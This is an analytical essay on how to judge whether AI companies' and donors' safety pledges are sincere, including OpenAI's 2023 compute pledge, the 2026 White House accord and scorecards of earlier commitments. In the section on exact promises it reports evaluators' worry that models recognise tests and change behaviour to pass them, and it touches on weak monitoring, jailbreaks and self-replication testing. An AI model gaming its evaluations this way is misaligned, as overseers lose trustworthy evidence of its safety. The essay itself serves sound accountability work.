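# How to judge whether pledges to AI safety by companies, funders and wealthy individuals are sincere

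## What makes a pledge sincere, and why a broken one may have been

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm through accidents, misuse or people losing control of the systems they have built. Much of that effort depends on promises by companies to test their models and hold back the dangerous ones, and by foundations and rich individuals to give money. Here, a pledge means a public statement that commits an actor to a future act, payment or restraint, whether or not the law can enforce it. Governments, charities, employees and the public have to decide how far to believe pledges, often years before they can see the outcome.

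Developers, the companies that build AI models, mostly make pledges about their conduct. They publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their most capable models for danger and what they will do if the models prove dangerous. They also sign joint declarations. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Its core is independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In November ten AI companies joined six governments in a "Paris call", agreeing to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong.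 How anyone would enforce this is still unclear, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out. Developers sometimes pledge money, or something close to it. For example, the $1 billion that OpenAI promised for cyberdefence consists of subsidised access to its own tools, according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026).

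Grant-making foundations pledge sums, causes and sometimes dates. The richest example, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, is unusual because it also appoints the board of the company whose shares would fund its grants. Washington Jewish Week's *The Promise of Billions* reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion when OpenAI finished restructuring.

Wealthy individuals usually pledge a share of their fortune. Anthropic's seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 IPO price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the timing, amounts and recipients remain open, so nobody can yet say how much, if any, would go to AI safety.

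### Meant, kept, enforceable

Arguments about the seven founders' pledge tend to mix up whether it is sincere, reliable or enforceable. A pledge is sincere if its maker intends, when making it, to carry it out. It is reliable if its maker will probably keep it, whatever the intention was. It is enforceable if somebody has the legal power to compel the maker to keep it or impose a penalty for breaking it.

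Enforceability is easy to judge here, because Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and not legally binding. Reliability depends partly on external circumstances, such as the share price when the cofounders can sell. Canelakes reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed their third day at $87.64, and that the cofounders may have to wait up to a year before selling. Sincerity depends on what the seven cofounders intended in 2026, which outsiders can only infer.

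Whether a pledge is sincere, whether it is enforceable and whether it is likely to be kept are separate questions. A smoker who swears to quit may be sincere but very unlikely to succeed. A manufacturer that signs a supply contract while planning to break it and pay the damages has made an enforceable promise insincerely. A chief executive who promises an audit only for the headline may still go through with it because backing out would be too embarrassing. The editorial in Washington Jewish Week rightly keeps these questions separate. It grants that the Anthropic founders' pledges are legally unenforceable, and concludes that their effect is uncertain, not that the founders are insincere.

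### What the law of insincere promises adds

Courts have had to deal with sincerity because American law treats entering a contract without intending to perform it as a kind of fraud. Ian Ayres of Yale and Gregory Klass of Georgetown wrote a book about such fraud, *Insincere Promises* (2005), and then revised its proposals as a set of draft rules. In *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*, Ayres and Klass (2006) write that a person who promises usually both takes on an obligation and tells the other party that she intends to meet it. Only her statement about her intention can be true or false. In *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, Ayres and Klass (2004) quote an English judge who said in 1885 that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

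If a promise is a lie, it is a lie when it is made, and nothing the promisor does afterwards can make that earlier statement false. Someone who breaks a promise may have meant it and later changed her mind. Ayres and Klass therefore state that non-performance is evidence about the original intention but "never dispositive". In *The promise is the lie*, Madnick (2026) warns that in legal practice, too, a claim that a promise was fraudulent needs facts showing that the promisor never intended to perform, and that a broken promise alone is not enough. A kept promise may also have been insincere when it was made, though people notice this less.

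Ayres and Klass list other evidence that a promisor did not intend to perform: a breach soon after the promise with no change of circumstances, no preparation to perform, knowledge when promising that performance was impossible, other deceptions, and similar promises broken without excuse or explanation. But a promisor who believed that performing would serve her own interest very probably did intend to perform. Partial performance is ambiguous, because it can show either good faith or an attempt to keep deceiving the other side.

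A Wisconsin case from 1965 shows why repeated broken assurances matter. The grocery chain Red Owl assured a man named Hoffman that $18,000 would get him a franchise store. After he sold his grocery, Red Owl raised the figure to $24,100 and then by another $2,000. He also sold his bakery building on the assurance that this was the last step. One failed assurance could be bad luck, but Ayres and Klass argue that a run of them suggests the company either never intended to deliver at those prices or was reckless about its chances of doing so.

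Ayres and Klass distinguish not intending to do something from intending not to do it, which matters for hedged promises, as most pledges to AI safety are. Suppose a developer takes an option on a neighbour's land, promising that within a year she will either buy it for $100,000 or pay him $5,000. She has not said that she intends to buy. But if she has already decided against it, and only wants to keep the land from a competitor, she has misled the neighbour, who priced the option on the belief that she might buy. Ayres and Klass apply this to an insurer that told its agents they would receive a yearly bonus while reserving the right to withhold it. The court rejected the agents' contract claim but remarked that the insurer had come "perilously near the perpetration of a fraud".

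An escape clause, meaning wording that lets the maker of a pledge drop or weaken it without formally breaking it, therefore reduces what the maker has claimed about her intention without reducing it to nothing. A clause saying only that a promise is not legally enforceable reduces it less, in Ayres and Klass's view, because people have many reasons for wanting to stay out of court besides a wish not to perform. On that reasoning the two halves of Anthropic's wording do different work. "Not legally binding" shields the founders from suits, whereas "revocable" reserves the right to stop. Neither would excuse a founder who had already decided to keep the money. (Excuse morally, that is. Ayres and Klass could find no case of a court imposing this kind of liability over a promise given for nothing in return.)

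Ayres and Klass think a promisor's intention matters to the person relying on the promise only as a sign of how likely performance is. They propose that, without other evidence, courts should read an ordinary promise as a claim that performance is at least fifty per cent likely. The likelihood varies with context, since an opium smoker who intends to quit is less likely to follow through than a dutiful roommate who intends to do the dishes. This is the right approach for a charity deciding whether to hire on the strength of a pledge, but it doesn't explain why people mind being lied to even when the money arrives.

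### Four ways to fail

Suppose a developer's managers have approved a launch schedule that gives outside experts four days with a model. If the developer then announces, in the week of a parliamentary hearing, that outside experts will have a month with every model before release, it is making a pledge it doesn't intend to keep.

A foundation promises ten years of grants for AI safety research, but after three years its trustees become convinced that engineered pandemics are the worse danger and move the money. They didn't lie, because they meant the pledge when they made it, though breaking it was a failure of reliability and perhaps of honour. Sincerity is harder to judge when the promisor has a condition she doesn't state. Nobody expects a promise to hold no matter what, and Ayres and Klass accept unspoken conditions as long as the promisor has no special reason to expect the circumstances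 that would release her. They are also more forgiving of a condition about bad news, such as rising costs, than of one about a better offer. A company might promise to delay a risky model, then abandon the delay when a rival launches. If the rival's launch came as a surprise, the company's intention changed. If its executives fully expected the launch when they promised, they never intended to delay in the circumstances they expected.

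People can also break a sincere pledge because they lose the means to keep it. Suppose an engineer pledges half her shares in a start-up to safety research, and the start-up then collapses, leaving the shares worthless. Her pledge was still sincere, unless she knew about a shortfall in the company's accounts when she announced it.

The last kind of failure is a dispute over what the pledge meant. Suppose a company promises to publish test results for every "new model", then labels its next release an update and publishes nothing. This failure is the hardest to judge, because people do honestly misunderstand their own commitments, and Ayres and Klass warn against treating every rival interpretation as an admission of insincerity. But some reinterpretations are hard to believe. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still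 caught influenza, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank, "shewing our sincerity in the matter". When a customer claimed the reward, the company argued that the advertisement had been mere puff. The court held the company to its offer. Ayres and Klass consider the defence plainly reckless, given the deposit.

All four of these invented promisors failed to deliver, but only the developer with the four-day schedule was certainly insincere. Any of them would have a motive to blame changed circumstances, so that excuse is weak evidence until someone checks it against the dates and the preparations.

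### Whose intention?

Unlike an engineer with shares, a developer or a foundation consists of many people whose intentions may differ, so "the company meant it" is ambiguous. A spokesperson can in good faith announce a pledge that the chief executive has no plan to fund. Ayres and Klass count this among the cases that courts overlook, in which an agent is mistaken about the principal's intention and makes a false statement without committing fraud. They leave open who the principal is when power is divided.

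Anthropic is a good test case because its division of control is documented. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, an entity owned by the seven cofounders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, and employees vote on a few limited questions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. So the founders could fully support a pledge by Anthropic, but keeping it could still depend on directors the trust chose.

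The most workable way to judge a pledge's sincerity is to ask whether the people who could carry it out or block it intended it to happen when it was made, and whether they gave anyone a budget, staff or a deadline. Junior staff who believe in the pledge are good evidence of the organization's culture, but their intentions don't make the pledge sincere, and neither do those of a founder who has lost control of the board.

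A sincere pledge may also be broken after the people who made it have left. Once most of the cofounders have gone and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic's board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The directors of 2040 will have promised nothing in 2026, and they could drop a pledge made that year without anyone having lied. The sincerity of a pledge's makers is therefore weaker evidence that it will be kept if it is meant to last decades than if it is due next spring, and rules that bind their successors matter more. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, directors would have to follow its public benefit provisions even if the trust's shares passed to an outsider. But the company also says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and such flexibility can be used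 either to protect a mission or to abandon a pledge.

### Trust, and the two ways to get it wrong

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* shows, but two accounts bear on pledges. One is Russell Hardin's "encapsulated interest" account, from *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he says that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. On this view, a regulator can trust a developer without thinking its executives are unusually virtuous, as long as the developer will continue to need the regulator's goodwill, and should trust it less if that need weakens.

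Laurence Becker objected that trust, as Hardin describes it, is indistinguishable from knowledge and power. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, thinks this objection is considerably over-simplified. Even if Becker is right, it matters little for judging pledges, where the aim is to know what the other side needs. A bigger gap in Hardin's account is that many pledges create no relationship to continue. A billionaire who promises money to recipients not yet chosen has no particular person to disappoint, so one has to rely on reputation and character, and Hardin's account helps less with those.

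The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that more trust is a foolish aim, citing the savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much. She thinks the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". In a lecture on auditors, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that misplaced trust is valuable to the person doing the deceiving. She objects equally to blanket suspicion. According to REF's *O'Neill 1*, a British research assessment document, she holds that suspicion needs particular reasons in particular cases, and that no general mechanism exists for assessing trust. This suggests that a checklist can't settle whether a pledge is sincere.

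Her position implies two opposite errors. The first is to believe a false pledge, which can do harm through what people do, or don't do, because they believe it. A charity might sign a lease expecting a grant that never comes. A government might put off legislating. Duball reports that after the White House accord, the United States will stick to self-regulation. To the extent that officials relied on the companies' word, a false pledge would leave the public without either legislation or the conduct the companies promised.

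The harm from dismissing a sincere pledge is easy to miss, because nobody sees the projects that were never planned. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes nonprofits preparing for money from Anthropic's founders and staff. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warns that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", so a charity that assumed the money would never come could have no projects ready if it did. The same report also gives a reason for doubt, as Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But if the public treats every pledge as empty words, those willing to make a sacrifice that an insincere rival could not match get no credit for it.

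Whether it is worse to trust a pledge that fails or to dismiss one that would be kept depends on who is deciding. A food bank that spends an afternoon on a grant proposal loses almost nothing if the founders keep their shares, so it can reasonably act on a pledge it thinks will probably fail. A laboratory that would first have to hire twenty people needs to be much more confident that the same seven donors will give.

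## Write down exactly what was promised

The food bank or the laboratory has to know what would count as paying before it can estimate how likely the founders are to pay. The smoke ball advertisement was unusually easy to test because it stated the sum, who would pay it and what would trigger payment. A company that says only that it takes safety seriously has said nothing that a later event could contradict.

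To turn an announcement into a claim that can fail, copy out the maker's own words and use them to answer nine questions:

- Whom does the pledge bind? It could be a company, its foundation, or only the executive who posted it.
- What act does it promise? OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence, for instance, is subsidised access and not a grant.
- How much of it?
- Measured against what? A percentage needs a total, and the total needs a date.
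- By when?
- On what conditions?
- With what escape clauses?
- Who can change it, and do they have to tell anyone?
- What observation would show a breach?

If the maker's words don't answer a question, the field should stay empty. An assessor who fills it with what a sensible promisor would have meant is testing a pledge the assessor wrote. If the words allow two answers, the record should include both. The last field needs an answer before the outcome is known, because afterwards the maker's friends and critics will each choose the reading that suits them.

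### From "must" to "may"

The verb largely determines how much a pledge commits its maker to. "Must" and "shall" state a duty but are rare in voluntary pledges. "Will" commits the maker to a result, as do "agree to" and "commit to" when a specific act follows. A company that says it is "committed to safety" has promised nothing specific. "Aim to", "plan to" and "intend to" commit the maker only to an attempt, and "may" commits the maker to nothing.

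One announcement can use several of these strengths. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating" a share of its computing power to the problem, that its "goal" was to solve it in four years, and that it was "planning" to share more of its roadmap. If the problem is still unsolved in July 2027, OpenAI will have missed a goal without breaking a promise. "Dedicating" is much stronger because it describes something already under way.

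A weak verb such as "aim" makes a breach harder to show, but the pledge still has content. On Ayres and Klass's reasoning, a company that says it aims to do something it has no plan to do has misstated its intention. Evidence of this would be that the company never tried, for example that it never budgeted for the work.

Reporters often strengthen the verb in a pledge, so the original is worth finding. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, for instance, describes the White House accord as "requiring" layers of controls and refers to what the document "mandates", although the article also calls the commitment voluntary.

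### OpenAI's 20%

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute, or computing power. Compute is mostly time on specialised chips, and AI researchers can do little without it. The pledge sounded exact, and Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, said 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

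But the announcement contains two versions of the pledge. At the top, OpenAI says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, which means making superintelligent systems follow human intent. OpenAI calls the new team, Superalignment, its "chief basic research bet" but expects "many teams to contribute". So a reader could think the compute was promised to Superalignment alone or to everyone at OpenAI who worked on the problem.

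It was also unclear what the 20% was a share of. "Secured to date" suggests a fixed quantity, the compute OpenAI owned or had contracted for by 5 July 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* interpreted it that way, referring to "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. Shapira's opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* left out the date and said the team would get 20% of OpenAI's compute resources.

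The team's own members did not know the schedule either. A source told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had set clear metrics, and that the promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Kahn does not say how much compute the company had secured. To illustrate how much these readings differ, suppose it had secured 100 chips, and call one chip running for one year a chip-year.

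| Reading | Owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 100 chips, for all four years | 20 chip-years | 80 chip-years |
| 5 of the 100 chips, for all four years | 5 chip-years | 20 chip-years |
| A trickle for three years, then the bulk | 1 or 2 chip-years | 20 chip-years |
| 20% of all OpenAI's chips, if the total doubles every year | 20 chip-years | 300 chip-years |

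The largest total is fifteen times the smallest, and each of the four readings fits some version of the pledge circulating in July 2023.

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On 21 May Kahn reported, citing half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came out of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff forced Altman's return. Another said the team had been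 short of compute from the start.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike in public, writing that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They described relying more on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. They were defending a change in research strategy, and in the passages Kahn quotes they do not address the 20%.

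Whether OpenAI broke the pledge depends on when the compute was due and who was supposed to receive it. If OpenAI owed the team 20% from the beginning, it broke the pledge, assuming Kahn's sources are right. If it owed the team only 5% at first, their account doesn't settle the matter, because a team that received 4% would have been far short of 20% but almost on schedule. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute to the fourth year, nobody could prove a shortfall before July 2027. If the compute was promised to the team itself, disbanding the team made the pledge impossible to keep on any schedule. If it was promised to the whole effort to solve the problem, other staff could have gone on using it.

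Some of these readings are more believable than others. A company that hopes to solve a problem in four years has little reason to withhold most of the equipment until the last year, and the announcement mentioned the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. The refused requests are stronger evidence than the missing percentage, since it is hard to think of an honest schedule on which managers would keep turning away a team so far below its eventual share. Kahn's sources were anonymous, understandably, since some feared for their jobs or their shares, but this means outsiders can't check them. On this evidence, OpenAI probably failed to keep the pledge as most readers understood it. It is harder to tell whether the company was insincere in July 2023. The lack of any metric suggests that nobody had prepared to keep the promise, which Ayres and Klass count as evidence against a promisor,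 but a company in a hurry could have meant the promise without working out the numbers.

Altman later reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources to "safety measures", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This differs from the 2023 pledge in two ways. The 20% is now a share of the company's computing resources, with no mention of July 2023, so the amount could be far larger. The purpose is also much wider. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation, all of which could plausibly count as safety measures. OpenAI could therefore meet the later pledge in full while devoting very little compute to the problem that prompted the earlier one.

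OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, its rule for deciding what counts as alignment work, and how much compute that work used each quarter. Neither Kahn nor The Decoder gives a figure from OpenAI for any of these. Without those figures, outsiders can't confirm or refute Altman's version.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It was signed by President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI. The pledge doesn't bind Microsoft or the chipmaker AMD, whose heads attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

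On 3 December officials met the six companies again and the White House announced some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same announcement, adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The nine fields now look like this:

| Field | Text signed on 29 September | Added on 3 December |
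|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | The same six, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI |
| What act | Run internal controls on models; empower a team to check them; partner with an outside auditor or evaluator; designate an independent board committee | Form the team; hire the auditor; announce a timetable for the controls; set minimum standards; convene the committee |
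| How much | Empty | Empty |
| Measured against what | Whether controls operate "as intended" | Minimum internal standards, not yet set |
| By when | Empty | 31 December 2026 for the team, the auditor and the timetable; 31 January 2027 for the standards and the committee's meeting |
| Conditions | None | None |
| Escape clauses | None, but the whole accord is voluntary | The companies only "will aim to" hold the committee's meeting |
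| Who can change it | Empty | Empty |
| What would show a breach | Empty | A company with no auditor on 1 January 2027, for example |

The December dates are an improvement because they give outsiders something to check. But some of the promises are worded more strongly than others. The companies "agreed to" form a team and hire an auditor, and "committed to" having minimum standards, but they "will aim to" have the board committees meet, so a company whose committee hasn't met by 31 January can say that it tried.

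However, a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 30 December, before the auditor had examined anything. The accord doesn't specify how many days the auditor gets, which models it sees or how often it returns. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't set up a common auditor or specify a single method of testing. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators said that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what goes into their reports. The companies could still have specified the number of days. Several evaluation groups have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

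The phrase "as intended" is a bigger weakness. The outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs its monitoring to catch one dangerous act in three, and it does, the auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended. Minimum standards might fix this, depending on who writes them. At present the standards are "internal", and the signatories have also given themselves the job of meeting regularly to establish industry standards.

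Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor report to a committee of the company's own board, which is supposed to see that problems get fixed. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories say the accord's four steps will give "the public confidence" in the technology, but none of the steps obliges anyone to publish a finding. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised much the same problem two weeks before the signing. In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), she says that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear allocation of responsibilities. The accord includes a duty to fix deficiencies and a rough allocation of responsibilities, but the standards are still to come and there is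 no such way to tell outsiders.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, under a headline that includes the phrase "giant loophole"; her firm provides this kind of assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules because careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in demanding standards that their own firms could meet, though anyone can see the empty fields. Zuckerberg in effect answers that the accord is a starting point for industry-wide standards. That is fair for a page agreed at one meeting, and the December dates support him a little.

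The government may fill more of the fields. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force that Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate AI policy, has said that officials must make sure the commitments turn into action. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force is considering requiring developers to report incidents. Its recommendations are due 120 days after it was set up, at the beginning of February 2027. That is just after the last of the companies' own deadlines, so Clayton could have the first results when he decides whether to recommend something stronger.

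### Exact promises about an uncertain science

Many developers would reasonably object that exact pledges are unwise in a field that changes so quickly. OpenAI warned in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", and if a more promising line of work had needed people more than chips, keeping to its 20% pledge would have wasted chips. Similarly, a company that had promised to run one named test before every release might have to keep running it after it had stopped being informative. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models recognising when they are being tested and changing their behaviour to pass. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has called for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

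This is a good argument against fixing methods in advance, but a much weaker one for leaving out amounts, dates and names. OpenAI didn't need new science to say how many chips it had in July 2023 or which team would get them, and the accord's signatories could have agreed in September that each auditor's findings would be published.

Even when the method has to stay open, whoever makes a pledge can say in advance how it may change. OpenAI could have promised its Superalignment team a fixed number of chip-hours, with at least a quarter delivered by July 2024, and published the amount used each year. It could also have let the team's heads release some of the compute for other safety work, provided they explained why in public and the total stayed the same. OpenAI could then have moved from theory towards testing, as Altman and Brockman wanted, and everyone would have known by the summer of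 2024 whether it had kept its word.

A badly written revision rule is an escape clause. If the pledge's maker alone can decide that circumstances have changed, and can act without notice, the rule permits any breach. A useful rule states who may change the pledge and what evidence would justify the change, requires notice before the change takes effect, and keeps the old promise in force until then. An outsider can then ask the same nine questions about the revision rule as about the pledge.

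## Check what companies did about earlier pledges

Once an assessor has written down what a company promised, the next step is to find out what it did. The large AI developers have been signing safety pledges since 2023, so most have a track record. The most detailed comparison of their promises with their conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers eight voluntary commitments that President Biden's White House secured in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July of that year, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The paper scored all 16 on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

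### From a promise to a score

The White House text didn't define what would count as keeping any of the commitments, so Wang and colleagues split it into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and wrote a criterion for each. With 16 companies, that made 480 yes-or-no questions. They read the companies' own blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they reasoned that a company should be able to control its score by deciding what to publish. Two of the four authors separately answered every question and agreed on 363. All four settled the rest by discussion.

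| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find out what harm they could do) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
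| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

One of the three indicators on weights shows how the method works. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Among other things, the companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch staff who might steal or leak the weights, with protection as strong as they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues scored companies on whether they run such a programme for their models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme. Nvidia and Salesforce sell insider-threat detection to customers but scored zero because they had not disclosed using it on their own AI systems. OpenAI also scored zero, although the source cited next to its score is an article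 headed "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees".

The companies promised a robust programme, but under this criterion a company could get the point for having any programme at all. The evidence for Anthropic is a mention in a policy document, which shows that Anthropic says it has a programme but shows little about how well the programme works.

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages depend on the version of the paper. Wang and colleagues give 52% overall and 17% for the security of weights in the abstract of the version published in October 2025, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero on weights. The averages are 53% and 23% in the results of a revised preprint, which is the source of the table above. The difference on weights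 comes entirely from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues gave it all three points by default in the preprint's tables because, as far as they knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average is 17% and 11 companies are at zero.

### What a zero means, and what a point means

A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that publishing too much about how a company protects its model weights could make them less secure. But for every indicator on weight security, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, so companies can safely disclose some information.

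A zero should count more heavily against a company if companies that keep the promise in question usually say so in public. Suppose an assessor believes that 70 of every 100 companies that promised an insider-threat programme have one, but that only one in five of those would describe it publicly. Then 14 companies would get the point and 86 would get a zero, though 56 of those 86 would have a programme. A zero therefore lowers the assessor's estimate that a company has a programme from 70% to 65%, which is hardly worth reporting. Companies have more reason to publicise a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, because it is useless if nobody has heard of it. If nine in ten companies with a bounty advertise it, a zero lowers an estimate of 70% to 19%. Zeros on bounties are therefore much stronger evidence of a broken promise than zeros on insider threats, though both count the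 same in the total.

Some of the points are as uninformative as the zeros. The 92% for watermarking includes eight companies that got full marks because they make no audio or image models. Seven of Palantir's 14 points in the preprint's tables were defaults of this kind. Leaving out the questions that didn't apply to each company lowers Palantir's score from 47% to 30%, but Anthropic's only from 80% to 77%.

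Splitting a promise into indicators can also change its meaning. The companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, *or* to include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Google scored 50% even though it had extended its existing programme to cover generative AI, which on a plain reading is all it had promised. Adobe, Amazon, Inflection and Meta lost half their marks in the same way. If either option is enough, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

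Another assessor found the same companies' bounties weaker than these scores suggest. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first signatures, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman as saying that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. He also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models altogether, whereas Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for a bounty that covered them. This disagreement is factual, so an assessor should check the programme's rules as they stood on the relevant date rather than choose the source that seems more trustworthy. A company's reply can also help the assessor. Stein-Perlman complained that Meta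 did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be seen as a precursor. This only partly answers the complaint, because the commitments named self-replication separately from hacking.

A company can also score well for doing what it would have done without any pledge. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, plausibly, because describing what a product can do also advertises it. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

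To learn whether a pledge changed anything, an assessor needs to know what the company was doing before it signed. This is easier to record at the time than to reconstruct later, so anyone who plans to score the White House accord of 2026 should start recording now. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes that the accord doesn't appear to go much further than commitments the companies had already made. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said that they would bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. If they have such evaluators in 2027, they will have kept a promise, but the accord will deserve little of the credit.

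Finally, the total depends on how much each part counts. Counting all 30 indicators equally gives public reporting, which has seven, more than twice the influence of model-weight security. If the eight commitments count equally instead, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, though OpenAI still comes first and Apple last. Differences of a few points between companies therefore mean very little, and for someone who cares mainly about stolen weights, the row on weight security is a better guide than the total.

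### Grades from a panel

A checklist treats a token effort and a serious one alike. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute instead gives experts the evidence and lets them judge. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and it published the index's fourth edition in July 2026.

The index covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, read evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged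 the grades without revealing who gave which grade.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
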